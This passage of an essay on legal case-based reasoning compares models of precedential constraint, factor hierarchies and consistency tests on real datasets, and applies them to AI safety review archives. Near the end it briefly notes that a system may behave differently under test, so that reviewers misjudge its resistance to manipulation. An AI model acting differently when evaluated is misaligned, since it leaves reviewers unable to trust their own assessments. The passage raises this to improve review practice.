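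The table applies the models to the precedent of 30 months and 60 percent, in which the court said that 12 months is enough. The results for Rigoni's model are based on the assumption that stays of 12 months or more favor change, and on Prakken's limits for income. In every model, the user has to specify the order of the values on each dimension, from knowledge of the field or data on past decisions. The second column shows what else the user has to specify.

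| Model | Also needed | 24 months, 75% | 24 months, 50% | 24 months, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fortiori | Nothing | Open | Open | Open |
| Horty, 2019 | A reason with a reference value and the side it favors | Open | Open | Open |
| Horty, 2019, first repair | The same | Change | Open | Open |
| Prakken, complete rules | A threshold on every dimension | Change | Open | Open |
| Rigoni | A reason, and which values favor which side in general | Change | Change | Open |
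| Prakken, partial rules | Thresholds on the dimensions in the rule | Change | Change | Change |

The last row should worry a safety reviewer because, under partial rules, a reviewer who forgets to mention a dimension makes it irrelevant to every later case that satisfies the rule. Complete rules are probably the best choice for a safety archive. They require more paperwork, but a reviewer with no view about a dimension can enter the value of the system under review.

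### Trading one dimension for another

The taxpayer with 24 months and 75 percent might argue that the extra income makes up for the missing six months. None of these models can calculate whether it does. The stated thresholds can settle the case, but only because 24 months is more than 12 and 75 percent is more than 60.

Bench-Capon explains why trade-offs are hard to add. An extra factor for the plaintiff always strengthens the plaintiff's position, which means that many sets of factors can be ranked before anyone reads a precedent. Such a ranking is often impossible when facts vary by degree. For example, nobody can say in advance whether a 20-month stay with one other favorable fact is better than a 12-month stay with two. Each precedent therefore supports fewer conclusions about other cases.

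In their 2023 paper, Bench-Capon and Atkinson propose handling trade-offs earlier, during factor assignment, when someone judges which factors are present. They treat a 24-month stay as just a fact. The reason for change is that the taxpayer earned enough abroad given the length of the stay, and this single factor depends on both dimensions. If we plot the length of the stay against the share of foreign income, past cases mark out one region where the factor is present and another where it isn't. No court has decided a case in the strip between them, and each new decision there narrows it.

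Some stays abroad are too short for any income to make up for, and some may be long enough whatever the income. Bench-Capon and Atkinson assign separate factors to these stays and to very low and very high incomes. A taxpayer who was away for a month but earned nearly everything abroad then has one factor on each side, and the judge has to rank the two as in the ordinary reason model.

The boundary doesn't have to be straight. In one illustration from *Dimensions and Values*, an absence of less than 12 months is never enough. After that, the share of income that a taxpayer may still earn at home rises steeply until 18 months, then more slowly to a maximum of 75 percent at 30 months. The slope shows how much extra income from abroad makes up for a shorter absence, so that amount depends on the length of the absence.

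*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) turns these ideas into argument schemes with questions for a critic. The scheme for a single dimension is close to a fortiori reasoning. For example, a court held that sending drawings to about 100 recipients counted as disclosure to outsiders, so sending them to 150 counts too. A critic can ask whether 150 is so many that a stronger factor applies, or whether another court has excused 200. If the new case involved only 90 recipients, someone could still argue that 90 is close enough to 100.

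The trade-off scheme fits a line to past cases. In trade-secret law, a defendant gains a competitive advantage if the secret saves enough time or money. Suppose that courts found such an advantage in two cases, one in which the defendant saved 8 months and $500,000, and another in which the defendant saved 24 months and $100,000. If m is the money saved in units of $100,000 and t is the time saved in months, the line through these two cases is

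4m + t = 28

A new defendant who saved $300,000 and 18 months scores 12 + 18 = 30, which is above the line, so the factor is present. If the defendant had saved only 14 months, the score would be 26 and the factor would be absent. A critic can look for a past case that doesn't fit. If a court had found no advantage in a saving of $400,000 and 13 months, which scores 29, a straight line could not be right. A critic can also ask whether the line should be lower, since two findings of an advantage don't show how little would have been enough.

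The defendant with $300,000 and 18 months saved less money than one earlier defendant and less time than the other, so neither precedent forces a finding for the defendant. That finding depends on assuming that $100,000 is always worth four months. Prakken places this kind of balancing outside the models of constraint and treats it as a way to argue about cases that the precedents leave open.

That seems right for safety reviews, where it can be dangerous to approve everything that falls between two approved cases. Suppose reviewers have approved one agent that works alone for a day but can spend only $10, and another that can spend $10,000 but works alone for only ten minutes. If they also approved everything on a straight line between the two, they would allow an agent that works alone for half a day with $5,000. But the first agent may have been safe only because it had almost no money,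 and the second only because it had almost no time.

Some requirements allow no trade-off. Bench-Capon's example is the British pension. In 1999 a woman of 59 could not receive it, however favorable the rest of her case was, and citing the otherwise identical case of a woman of 60 didn't help. British unemployment benefit had both kinds of requirement. Claimants had to be under pension age and have paid enough contributions, and nothing could make up for failing either condition. They also had to be seeking suitable employment, which was the only condition that required weighing their health, previous occupation and length of unemployment against one another. A reviewer who uses a trade-off scheme therefore has to specify which dimensions can make up for each other and at what rate, and keep the absolute requirements out of the calculation.

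## Deciding whether a difference matters

In most of the models so far, a single relevant difference lets a judge decline to follow a precedent, however little it matters. For example, a judge deciding F1 can decline to follow c1 because F1 involved no deception, even though it involved a bribe. A program can discount this difference only if someone has encoded the fact that bribery and deception are both improper ways to get a secret. CATO's factor hierarchy records this kind of knowledge.

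### Playing a difference down or up

The hierarchy has CATO's 26 basic factors at the bottom and five issues at the top, such as whether the information was a trade secret. Between them are 11 intermediate findings, which are conclusions a court might draw from the facts before deciding the issues. Each link is positive or negative. For example, a promise not to disclose the information supports the finding that the parties had an express confidentiality agreement, and a waiver of confidentiality opposes it. That finding supports the conclusion that they had a confidential relationship.

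When the plaintiff in F1 cites c1, the defendant will answer that there was no deception in F1. The plaintiff can downplay this difference by pointing to the bribe. Bribery and deception both support the finding that the defendant used questionable means, so the two cases are alike at that level.

Now suppose again that nobody in F1 paid a bribe. Nothing else in the case supports a finding of questionable means, so the defendant can emphasize the same difference by arguing that the c1 defendant cheated while the F1 defendant did nothing underhanded, and that the missing deception is a sign of this deeper contrast. CATO can generate either argument, and according to *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997), it blocks interpretations that other factors strongly contradict.

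In the original F1, the plaintiff can also play down the other distinction from c1, which is that the product in F1 could be reverse-engineered. The information in c1 was available elsewhere, and both facts support the finding that outsiders could get the information without the plaintiff's help. It is harder for the defendant to play down the distinction between F1 and c2. The plaintiff in F1 took security measures, and nothing in c2 supports a finding that its plaintiff tried to keep the information secret.

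Some of these replies are better than others. The plaintiff in F1 could also argue that the deception found only in c1 is cancelled out by a weakness found only in c1, the information's availability elsewhere. But availability has nothing to do with how the defendant behaved. In *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, Bench-Capon (2021) considers the bribe a much better answer, and gives the rule that a reply is more persuasive the closer the two factors are to their common ancestor in the hierarchy.

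Even two factors directly under the same finding may differ in weight. A secret's disclosure in a public forum and particular competitors' knowledge of it both support the finding that the information was known. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out in *Factors, Issues and Values* that it is unclear which should count for more.

A developer might make the same kind of argument to a safety reviewer. Suppose a person had to confirm every purchase the approved system made, and the new system has a spending limit instead. Both safeguards support the finding that the system can't lose much money. The reviewer must still judge whether the limit protects users as well as the person did, because the hierarchy doesn't contain the answer.

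### Sixty-seven million combinations

A way of dismissing differences is also useful in practice, because past cases cover few of the possible combinations of factors. CATO has 13 factors for each side, which can combine in 8,192 ways per side and 67,108,864 ways altogether, but its case base has only 148 cases.

Under the a fortiori model, a precedent with three factors for the winner and two for the loser forces its outcome in 4,096 of these combinations. Even if no two precedents covered the same combination, 148 such precedents would settle less than 1 percent of the combinations. Coverage is better in practice because real disputes are not spread evenly over the combinations, and most involve only a handful of factors. Still, a lawyer who wants to avoid a precedent will almost always find some factor that distinguishes the new case.

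One remedy is to compare cases by their intermediate findings alone. Eleven findings give 2,048 combinations, and five issues give only 32. But this comparison would miss any differences that matter between cases with the same findings.

Another approach is to compare the purposes, or values, that the factors serve. One analysis of trade-secret law uses five values, including respecting confidentiality agreements and discouraging questionable means. With five values, there are at most 1,024 comparisons. But judges often don't mention purposes, and different facts serve the same purpose to different degrees. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues prefer to keep all the factors and split each case into smaller questions.

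### One issue at a time

Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, split cases by issue. They take the issues of trade-secret law from the Restatement of Torts, an authoritative summary of American law on civil wrongs, and connect them by strict logic:

plaintiff wins ↔ trade secret ∧ misappropriated

trade secret ↔ valuable ∧ secrecy maintained

misappropriated ↔ improper means ∨ (information used ∧ confidential relationship)

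Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ↔ means "exactly when". A judge uses precedents only at the lowest level, to weigh the factors for and against an issue such as "valuable", and not in applying these three rules. When weighing the factors for one issue, the judge ignores any difference that bears only on other issues.

Tony Mason's suit over Lynchburg Lemonade shows how much depends on whether we compare whole cases or individual issues. Bench-Capon and Atkinson's precedents include *K & G Oil Tool*, in which the plaintiff's unique product outweighed the fact that it could be reverse-engineered, and *National Instrument Labs*, in which the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential outweighed its disclosure in negotiations. If we compare whole cases, neither precedent controls Mason's, because the plaintiff in *K & G* hadn't disclosed anything in negotiations and nobody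 in *National Instrument Labs* could have reverse-engineered the product. If we take the issues one at a time, the precedents require a decision for Mason.

| Issue | For Mason | Against Mason | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the information valuable? | Unique product | Reverse-engineerable | *K & G* |
| Was secrecy maintained? | Security measures | Nothing | Uncontested |
| Was there a confidential relationship? | Defendant knew it was confidential | Disclosed in negotiations | *National Instrument Labs* |
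| Was the information used? | No factor | No factor | Presumed, unless the defendant contests it |

Jack Daniel's couldn't defeat this argument by pointing out that the two precedents are about different things, because each has to match Mason's case on only one issue. (The precedents come from courts that couldn't literally bind an Alabama judge, so the example tests the method and not the law of Alabama.)

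Splitting cases into issues also reduces the number of factor combinations, because the combinations for separate issues are added instead of multiplied. Suppose one issue has six factors for each side and another has seven. The first has 4,096 combinations and the second has 16,384, for a total of 20,480 instead of 67 million. With five issues and three factors for each side on each issue, the total is 320. A prediction program that worked issue by issue almost never abstained.

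Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues take this to its limit by rebuilding CATO's hierarchy as 37 questions with only two inputs each. For example, whether a confidentiality agreement exists depends on whether the defendant agreed not to disclose the information and whether the plaintiff waived confidentiality. Two yes-or-no inputs can combine in four ways, so four precedents are enough for each question, and 4 × 37 = 148 are enough for the whole domain. Some questions need no precedent, since nobody would dispute that a waiver ends an agreement. CATO also has exactly 148 cases, but this is probably a coincidence.

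The estimate assumes that the precedents are well chosen, that every factor is clearly present or absent, and that the law is settled. It also assumes that the issues are combined by strict logic, so a very strong showing on one cannot make up for a narrow loss on another. If it could, judges would have to compare combinations across issues, which could add another 16,384 comparisons in the two-issue example.

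Safety reviewers could adopt the same discipline by treating help with weapons and resistance to manipulation, for example, as separate issues, each of which a system has to pass. If a new system differed from an approved one on only one issue, the earlier approval could still settle the other. But reviewers could miss dangers that arise only when two features combine. If web access belongs to one issue and the ability to run code to another, each may look acceptable while nobody considers what the system could do with both. Reviewers would need a separate issue for such combinations.

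### When one precedent supplies a finding for another

Bench-Capon and Atkinson's method has one step from the factors to the issues. Hierarchical models let precedents control the intermediate findings too. van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, extend the a fortiori model in this way. In their model, the case base forces a finding p in a new case f if f already contains p, or if some precedent g contains p and meets two conditions:

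- Everything that supports p in g is also present or forced in f.
- Everything that opposes p and is present or forced in f was also present in g.

The outcome is the highest finding in the hierarchy. To test whether precedents force it, a program works down from there, checking at each level whether they force the findings below, until it reaches the basic factors. Precedents can't force the basic factors, because these have to come from the facts.

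Suppose the parties in a new case had a confidential relationship and the plaintiff made efforts to keep the information secret. No court has yet decided whether the information was a trade secret. In precedent G, the plaintiff won because there was a confidential relationship and a trade secret, even though the defendant could have obtained the information legitimately. G doesn't require a win for the plaintiff in the new case, because that case lacks the finding of a trade secret.

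In precedent H, a court found that the information was a trade secret because the plaintiff had tried to keep it secret, even though others knew it or could obtain it. H therefore forces the finding of a trade secret in the new case. Given that finding, G forces a win for the plaintiff, a result that neither precedent would force alone.

The argument works even if the plaintiff in H lost for some other reason, because it depends on what the court found about the trade secret. Similarly, if reviewers found a system's activity logs adequate but refused the system for another reason, a developer could still cite the finding about the logs. This is possible only if the reviewers wrote down their findings as well as the refusal.

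The defendant can use findings too. Suppose the information in H was not known or available to others, but another precedent forces the finding that the information in the new case was known or available. The new case then has a weakness that H lacked, so H no longer forces the finding of a trade secret. The plaintiff's argument from G, which depends on that finding, also fails.

### How strong is a finding?

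A precedent about findings can cover cases that have no basic factors in common with it. Canavotto and Horty defend this in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* with another example about Jack and Jo's children, who this time want ice cream. The parents agree that good behavior at home counts in favor of ice cream and bad behavior at school counts against it. A child who folds their clothes or makes their bed has tidied their room, which is good behavior at home. Being inattentive in class and interrupting the teacher are both bad behavior at school.

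*Intermediate factors and precedential constraint* (Bench-Capon, 2024) uses a simplified version. On Monday Max has folded his clothes but been inattentive in class, and Jo lets him have ice cream. Emma, who has made her bed but interrupted her teacher, then asks Jack for ice cream. If Jo decided that good behavior at home outweighs bad behavior at school, Jack has to say yes. If Jo decided only that folding clothes outweighs inattention, Jack can say no, because neither fact is present in Emma's case.

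Canavotto and Horty argue that the narrower reading leaves out Jo's actual reason. Both children behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and Jo has already decided which matters more. Bench-Capon replies that a finding can be stronger or weaker depending on the facts behind it. Inattention affects only the child who isn't listening, while an interruption disrupts the whole class. Jack can think that a tidied room makes up for inattention but not for interrupting without disagreeing with Jo.

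According to Bench-Capon, Jo's broad ranking is safe to apply only if folded clothes and a made bed are equally good, and inattention and interruption are equally bad. The parents could establish this by deciding all four pairings of good and bad behavior, but then they would have a precedent for each pairing, and the broad ranking would add nothing. Bench-Capon concludes that intermediate findings are useful for explaining a decision but should play no part in determining which outcomes it forces in later cases.

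Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) answer this for the a fortiori version of the hierarchy in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*. They point out that their model doesn't require anyone to record the findings. If Jack records only that Emma made her bed and interrupted her teacher, applying the model down to the basic factors still shows that Emma, unlike Max, didn't fold her clothes, so Jo's decision doesn't bind Jack.

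Prakken and van Woerkom's main reply is to treat findings as dimensions. Each finding gets a grade, and a higher grade is better for the child. For example, they assume that a made bed leaves a room tidier than folded clothes do.

| | Max | Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Tidiness of room | 2 | 3 |
| Behavior at home | 2 | 3 |
| Behavior at school | 3 | Not yet graded |
| Ice cream | Yes | Undecided |

Jo's decision requires Jack to give Emma ice cream only if her behavior was at least as good as Max's both at home and at school. Her behavior at home meets this condition, since 3 is more than 2. At school, the precedent guarantees Emma a grade of at least 3 only if no fact about school is worse for her than for Max. Emma interrupted her teacher and Max didn't, so that grade isn't guaranteed and Jack may refuse.

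Suppose that Emma was merely inattentive, like Max. The precedent guarantees her at least a 3 for school, and she has a 3 for home, so Jack has to give her the ice cream. A model that compares only basic factors would have let him refuse, because Emma made her bed whereas Max folded his clothes. The graded hierarchy therefore answers Bench-Capon's objection without making findings useless.

This is a good reply, but somebody has to decide that Emma's room deserves a 3 before the precedent can apply. Without a grade for her room or her behavior at home, the model would go back to comparing clothes with beds, and Jo's decision wouldn't bind Jack. If the parents disagree about how tidy the room is, Jo's decision about Max can't help them.

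Prakken and van Woerkom add that basic factors vary in strength too. A child can throw one toy or twenty, and how serious a bribe is depends on exactly what the defendant did. Bench-Capon's criticism therefore applies to the flat models as well, including the ones he prefers. His solution is to make the stronger and weaker versions separate factors, such as "bad" and "seriously bad" behavior, but someone then has to choose the cut-offs. As of December 2025, nobody had built a version of the hierarchical reason model with graded findings, so the reply doesn't yet extend to Canavotto and Horty's model.

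Bench-Capon's worry is especially serious for safety reviews, because words like "adequate" hide large differences. Reviewers might find the monitoring adequate for a system that answers customers' questions, and a later developer might cite that finding for a system that moves money between accounts. Along with each finding, reviewers should record how strong it was and which hazard it was strong enough for.

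The two sides also disagree about facts that only remove an objection. On Tuesday Emma has folded her clothes, interrupted her teacher and handed in her homework. Jack decides that the homework makes up for the interruption, so nothing counts against ice cream, and he says yes because she folded her clothes. Canavotto and Horty call the homework an "enabler" because it allows the folded clothes to count but isn't itself a reason for ice cream, since parents don't give treats for things they expect anyway.

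If we reduce the decision to basic factors and leave out the enabler, folding clothes seems to outweigh interrupting the teacher. Max, who folded his clothes, interrupted his teacher and did no homework, would then have to get ice cream, although nobody has decided such a case. Bench-Capon would include the homework in the reason. He accepts that enablers help explain decisions but argues that they don't change the logic, since "if E, then F is enough" is equivalent to "E and F together are enough."

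Bench-Capon's approach is safer for an approval file. Nobody approves a system just because it has a request filter, so a reviewer may give the system's usefulness as the only reason for approval. The approval would then seem to cover an equally useful system with no filter.

### Who draws up the hierarchy?

Bench-Capon also objects that intermediate findings are not part of the law. Judges have to resolve the issues, because statutes or authoritative commentaries set them out. But the people who built programs like CATO came up with the findings below the issues, and judges may never have heard of those findings. Canavotto and Horty don't dispute this for trade-secret law, but they think people often agree on intermediate findings in other areas. They also concede that if decision-makers don't agree on a hierarchy, rankings of its findings have little force. A safety organization can avoid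 this problem by officially adopting a hierarchy before its reviewers rely on it.

Drawing up a hierarchy is demanding, though. Van Woerkom and colleagues found no exact specification of one in the literature, so they wrote their own. Under their specification, a hierarchy must lead to a single outcome, no finding may support or oppose itself through a chain of others, and every link must count either for or against. Even the published diagram of CATO's hierarchy appears to have a link with the wrong sign.

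The analyst also has to decide how the inputs to each finding combine. Two inputs may both be necessary, either may be enough, or one may be an exception to the other. A mistake here can change the outcome of a case. When Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues turned CATO's hierarchy into strict yes-or-no rules, a reverse-engineerable product was enough to decide the case for the defendant, although plaintiffs had won a number of such cases. With enough time and skill, somebody could probably reverse-engineer almost anything, and courts have considered how hard it would be.

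New decisions don't correct these mistakes automatically. In Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues' approach, precedents can justify what is in the hierarchy, but only the analyst can change it, so they recommend the approach for settled areas of law. The legal scholar Edward Levi described case law as going through a period of flux, in which judges are still working out what matters, then a period of stability, and finally a breakdown that restarts the cycle. AI safety is surely still in flux, so a detailed hierarchy written today may leave out what matters most about next year's systems.

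A party who is losing under the hierarchy can challenge the hierarchy itself, for example by proposing an exception. In *Mineral Deposits v. Zigan*, one defendant received a spiral made by the plaintiff, removed its patents-pending label, and passed it on to another defendant, who cut it up and made molds from the pieces. A plaintiff could argue that the possibility of reverse-engineering a product shouldn't help a defendant who used restricted materials to copy it. A party can also propose a new route to a finding, such as adding blackmail to the list of illegal methods, or argue that an old preference no longer reflects what society wants.

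Such an argument can decide a case, as F1 shows. Bench-Capon and Atkinson list security measures under the issue of whether the plaintiff maintained secrecy, not under whether the information was valuable. The only fact in F1 that then bears on value is that the product can be reverse-engineered, so the information isn't valuable and the plaintiff loses.

But the court in Mason's case didn't mention the uniqueness of his drink when it explained why an easily copied recipe could still be a trade secret. Bench-Capon takes this to mean that Mason's security measures were enough to outweigh the ease of copying, and lists security measures under value as well. Mason's case then settles the issue of value for the plaintiff in F1. The plaintiff also wins on secrecy, because security measures outweighed a disclosure to outsiders in c1. Nobody contests that the bribe was improper, so the plaintiff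 now wins the case.

Both versions have the same facts and precedents, and the result depends on where the analyst puts one factor. Bench-Capon and Atkinson call the placement "a matter of legal analysis", meaning that lawyers would have to argue about it. A reviewer could likewise get a system approved by moving a safeguard from one issue to another, while appearing to follow every precedent. A safety organization should therefore treat changing the hierarchy like overruling a decision. Someone with the authority to overrule should have to approve the change, and reviewers should recheck the earlier cases whose outcomes would change.

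## Tests on real decisions and on the assignment of factors

Real archives are messier than the examples so far, in which a few precedents fit whichever model was under discussion. In 2024 van Woerkom and three co-authors measured how well several datasets fit the a fortiori model. They treated each row of a dataset as a decided case, with the columns as its facts and the label as its outcome. Few of the labels were decisions by a judge or an official, which greatly affects how the results should be interpreted.

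### Measuring consistency

A case is consistent if no other case in the collection forces the opposite outcome in it. The consistency of the whole collection is the percentage of cases that pass this test:

consistency = 100 × (1 − contradicted cases / all cases)

Each contradiction involves a pair of cases. Suppose an official rates a 35-year-old with five earlier offenses as a low risk and a 40-year-old with three as a high risk. If youth and earlier offenses both point toward high risk, the older person's high rating requires a high rating for the younger person, and the younger person's low rating requires a low rating for the older one. Both cases count as contradicted, and the measure doesn't show which rating was the mistake.

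Someone first has to decide which outcome each fact supports. Van Woerkom and co-authors did this with two statistical methods. Correlation looks at each feature separately, while logistic regression estimates the effects of all the features together. The choice of method can change the results, as in a synthetic dataset about a phone company's customers, where consistency was 59.2 percent with correlation and 95.6 percent with logistic regression.

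Correlation also handles rare categories badly. In one dataset, Asian defendants had the lowest reoffending rate, 28 percent, but made up only 0.4 percent of the people. The correlation between being Asian and reoffending was therefore close to zero, which put that category near the middle of the ranking. A safeguard that only two or three past AI systems had would look almost neutral for the same reason, even if it worked very well.

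The table gives the results with logistic regression.

| Dataset | Cases | Landmark cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 23 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law, all combinations of facts | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Phone company customers | 7,010 | 6,009 | 95.6% |
| University admissions | 500 | 90 | 91.2% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |

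A landmark case is one whose outcome no other case in the collection forces. The remaining cases are unnecessary as precedents, because the landmarks alone force the same outcomes as the full collection. Of the 8,124 mushroom cases, 23 are landmarks. A safety reviewer who inherits a large archive could therefore start by reading the landmarks.

The number of landmarks also helps in interpreting a consistency figure. Of the 7,010 phone customers, 6,009 are landmarks and only about 310 are contradicted, so at least about 5,700 have an outcome that no other case settles in either direction. The 95.6 percent is high mostly because the cases hardly constrain one another. A company whose AI releases all differed in some new respect could report perfect consistency for the same reason, so any published consistency figure should include the number of landmarks.

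### Two defendants and thousands of contradictions

COMPAS is a program that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica published data on people the program had scored in Broward County, Florida, including whether each reoffended within two years. Van Woerkom and co-authors described 5,873 of these people by age, sex, seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody, and number of earlier offenses. Only 473 of the cases were consistent.

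Two landmarks caused much of the inconsistency. One was the case of a 23-year-old man who was charged with a felony, had 11 earlier offenses, spent 70 days in jail, and did not reoffend. Taken as a precedent, his case contradicts those of 1,765 people who reoffended. The other was the case of a 49-year-old woman who had a minor charge, no earlier offenses and no time in jail, but did reoffend. Her case contradicts those of 2,296 people who did not.

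The obvious explanation for the low consistency is that the labels record what people did, and one person's behavior doesn't oblige anyone else to behave the same way. To test this explanation, van Woerkom and co-authors kept only age and earlier offenses and replaced the labels with the predictions of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and anyone with more than three earlier offenses. Consistency rose from 4.2 to 100 percent, and six landmarks among the 907 cases accounted for all the constraint.

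That result was nearly guaranteed, because the rule never counts youth or an extra offense in a person's favor. It shows that the labels caused the low score, but it doesn't show that human decision-makers would score high.

Safety reviewers could easily make the same mistake with incident records. If the case base recorded "caused no harm in its first year" as the outcome, a reckless system that avoided harm by luck would become a precedent for any less reckless system, which would cover nearly all of them. The outcome should be what the reviewers decided, and later harm is a reason to reconsider that decision.

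### Facts that change sides

Decisions that follow a strict rule can also score badly. The welfare data concern a fictional benefit, invented by Bench-Capon, for pensioners who visit a spouse in the hospital. The hospital must be within a certain distance if the spouse is an in-patient, and beyond that distance if the spouse is an out-patient. Greater distance therefore helps some applicants and hurts others, but the a fortiori model requires it to favor the same outcome in every case.

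All 99,988 outcomes follow the benefit's rules exactly, but fewer than half of the cases are consistent. In a smaller version with only age, sex, distance and type of patient, the precedents force a refusal for every possible applicant, including everyone who qualifies. After van Woerkom and co-authors dropped sex, distance and type of patient and simplified the rules to match, all cases were consistent.

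A program then looked for a possible applicant whose outcome no precedent settled, decided that case by the rules, and added it to the collection. It repeated this until 19 landmarks settled every possible case. The method only works if someone can decide each new case reliably, but a safety organization could use it to find hypothetical systems that its reviewers ought to discuss before a real one arrives.

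Some features of AI systems can also favor approval in one context and count against it in another. A high refusal rate is good if the requests are about nerve agents and bad if they are about first aid. A reviewer who enters one overall refusal rate as a dimension will get contradictions even when the reviewing was careful, or worse, a forced approval that nobody should give.

### Checking the program's own scores

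*A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) examines how COMPAS rated defendants, whereas the reoffending data show how they behaved. Because the ratings come in degrees, the precedents set a lowest and a highest permissible score instead of forcing one of two outcomes. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offense scored 5, and a 20-year-old man with four scored 8. A 25-year-old woman with two earlier offenses must then score between 5 and 8.

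For 11,671 people, the consistency of the risk scores was between 0 and 14 percent, depending on the kind of score, its format, and the method of ordering the dimensions. This was surprising because the developers of COMPAS had said that the scores came from regression models, and van Woerkom proved in a 2025 thesis that a large family of such models, including ordinary and logistic regression, always produces fully consistent scores. In these models, each input moves the score in only one direction, so a person who is worse on every input can't get a better score. Even in a fuller dataset with more of the program's inputs, the consistency of the raw risk scores was 0 percent.

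COMPAS may treat age in a more complicated way, as other researchers have suggested. Van Woerkom thinks it more likely that the data lack some of the inputs COMPAS uses, such as information about drug problems. If the 30-year-old woman had a serious drug problem and the 25-year-old had none, a score of 4 for the younger woman would not create a contradiction.

Similarly, if past approvals in safety files seem to contradict one another, the reviewers may have been careless, but they may also have known something they didn't write down. It is worth asking them before they leave the company.

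COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores. For these recommendations, the data contain the main inputs, and van Woerkom and colleagues found that 84 percent were consistent (the thesis gives 81 percent). When they replaced the raw scores with decile scores, which rank a person from 1 to 10 against a comparison group, consistency rose to 100 percent.

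That should be impossible, because putting scores into ten groups erases small differences, and a small difference is often all that frees a case from a precedent. Coarser scores can therefore create contradictions but never remove them, as the thesis also proves. The result arose because the conversion to deciles did not always preserve the order of the raw scores. One person with a raw score of 0.14 was in the seventh decile, while another with a lower raw score, 0.11, was in the eighth.

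The 2024 paper called this an error in the dataset. By 2025 van Woerkom had a better explanation, that COMPAS ranks different people against different comparison groups. A program sorted the scores into three groups, none of which contained conflicting conversions. Some of the reconstructed groups were more than 99.5 percent male, even though the program had no information about sex. Many earlier studies had compared decile scores directly, as if a 7 always meant the same thing.

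I think this is the most useful result in the series for a safety reviewer. A consistency test found a flaw in heavily studied data that earlier studies had largely overlooked. Two AI models' scores can also be on different scales, for instance because the developer changed the questions or gave the second model more attempts. Someone has to check that the scores are comparable before a reviewer concludes that a new model is at least as safe as an old one.

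### Decisions about fitness to drive

The Dutch driving-license study is closer to a safety review because it uses real decisions by medical experts. Nouwens and colleagues collected 15,843 cases from the Central Office of Driving Certification and described them along 123 dimensions, such as eyesight, heart disease and epileptic attacks. They set the direction of each dimension with van Woerkom's statistical tools and had experts check the result.

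The case base was 45 percent inconsistent, and its outcomes were real decisions. Some of the contradictions may come from missing facts or from medical conditions that interact, and others from experts who judged the same condition differently. The percentage doesn't show which cause applies, but the consistency check also identifies the pairs of files that conflict, so an office can reread them. Nouwens and colleagues list awareness of inconsistencies among the practical benefits of the method.

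The study also tested whether precedents can predict decisions. It used 80 percent of the cases as precedents and compared four rules on the remaining 20 percent.

| Rule for predicting the decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the most similar precedents | 92% |
| Follow the forced outcome; if there isn't exactly one, copy the most similar precedents | 91% |
| Follow the forced outcome; if there isn't exactly one, predict "fit" | 70% |
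| Follow the forced outcome; if there isn't exactly one, predict "unfit" | 64% |

The last two rows show roughly how often the precedents settled a case. When they did, both rules gave the same answer. Otherwise, one rule predicted "fit" and the other "unfit", so exactly one was right. If forced outcomes were always correct, the precedents must have settled 34 percent of the test cases. The remaining 66 percent would then add 36 points to one rule's accuracy and 30 to the other's, for totals of 70 and 64 percent. Forced outcomes are sometimes wrong, so the true share of settled cases could be higher, but the 91 percent in the second row limits it to about half.

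Plain similarity therefore predicted the decisions slightly better than the a fortiori model did, despite the objections to similarity scores. With more than 12,000 precedents, there was probably a very similar one for most applicants. An AI developer with thirty past releases can't assume that a new release will closely resemble one of them.

### What prediction can prove

Researchers in AI and law have used prediction as a test for decades. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley presented a program called IBP in 2003, and Matthias Grabmair presented VJAP in 2017. Both predict the outcomes of cases using a factor hierarchy like CATO's. IBP analyzes the issues one at a time. VJAP assesses how a decision would affect the values behind the law, and learns from past cases how to weigh these effects against one another.

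Aleven and Ashley have treated high accuracy as evidence that a model of legal reasoning is correct. In Nouwens and colleagues' presentation of the driving study, Prakken replies that this follows only under three conditions:

- The program and the human decision-makers apply the same knowledge.
- They reason with it in the same way.
- Different people decide the same case alike.

The third condition seems unlikely to hold at an office whose decisions are 45 percent inconsistent. Prakken also points out that the study didn't compare the program with human experts or test whether it was useful to them.

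These conditions are just as hard to meet in a safety review. A program that predicted 95 percent of a company's approvals would have learned what the reviewers tend to approve. If they had been too lenient with a certain kind of system for years, the program would be accurate partly because it reproduced their leniency.

### Who reads the file?

Someone has to judge which factors are present before applying any of these models. In an AI safety review, that can mean deciding from test results whether a system resists manipulation, and reviewers may record that factor wrongly if the system behaves differently under test.

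Language models can help find the facts in long documents. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes an experiment by Gray and others on court opinions about police who stop cars to search for drugs. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, marked the sentences that contained a factor and identified the factor. Its prompt included the annotation instructions and dozens of worked examples. Experts who started from these suggestions worked faster with no loss of quality. They also didn't come to rely on the suggestions completely, a common worry with this kind of help.

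Drawing up the list of factors in the first place is harder. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, had language models produce factors and definitions from raw court opinions, with little human editing. The resulting lists predicted outcomes moderately well, but not as well as lists written by experts.

A safety organization doesn't have a thirty-year-old list of factors to start from, so even a mediocre first draft of one might save it time. But like HYPO's list of dimensions, the draft will probably omit anything earlier decision-makers didn't consider.

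### How reliable are the labels?

Zhang and Ashley's *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) provides the most detailed recent figures on CATO's 26 factors. Zhang and Ashley had one language model write passages of two to four sentences, each meant to express a single factor. For example, a passage about a company that keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls expresses the factor "no security measures". A second model labeled every passage without being shown the intended factor, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any.

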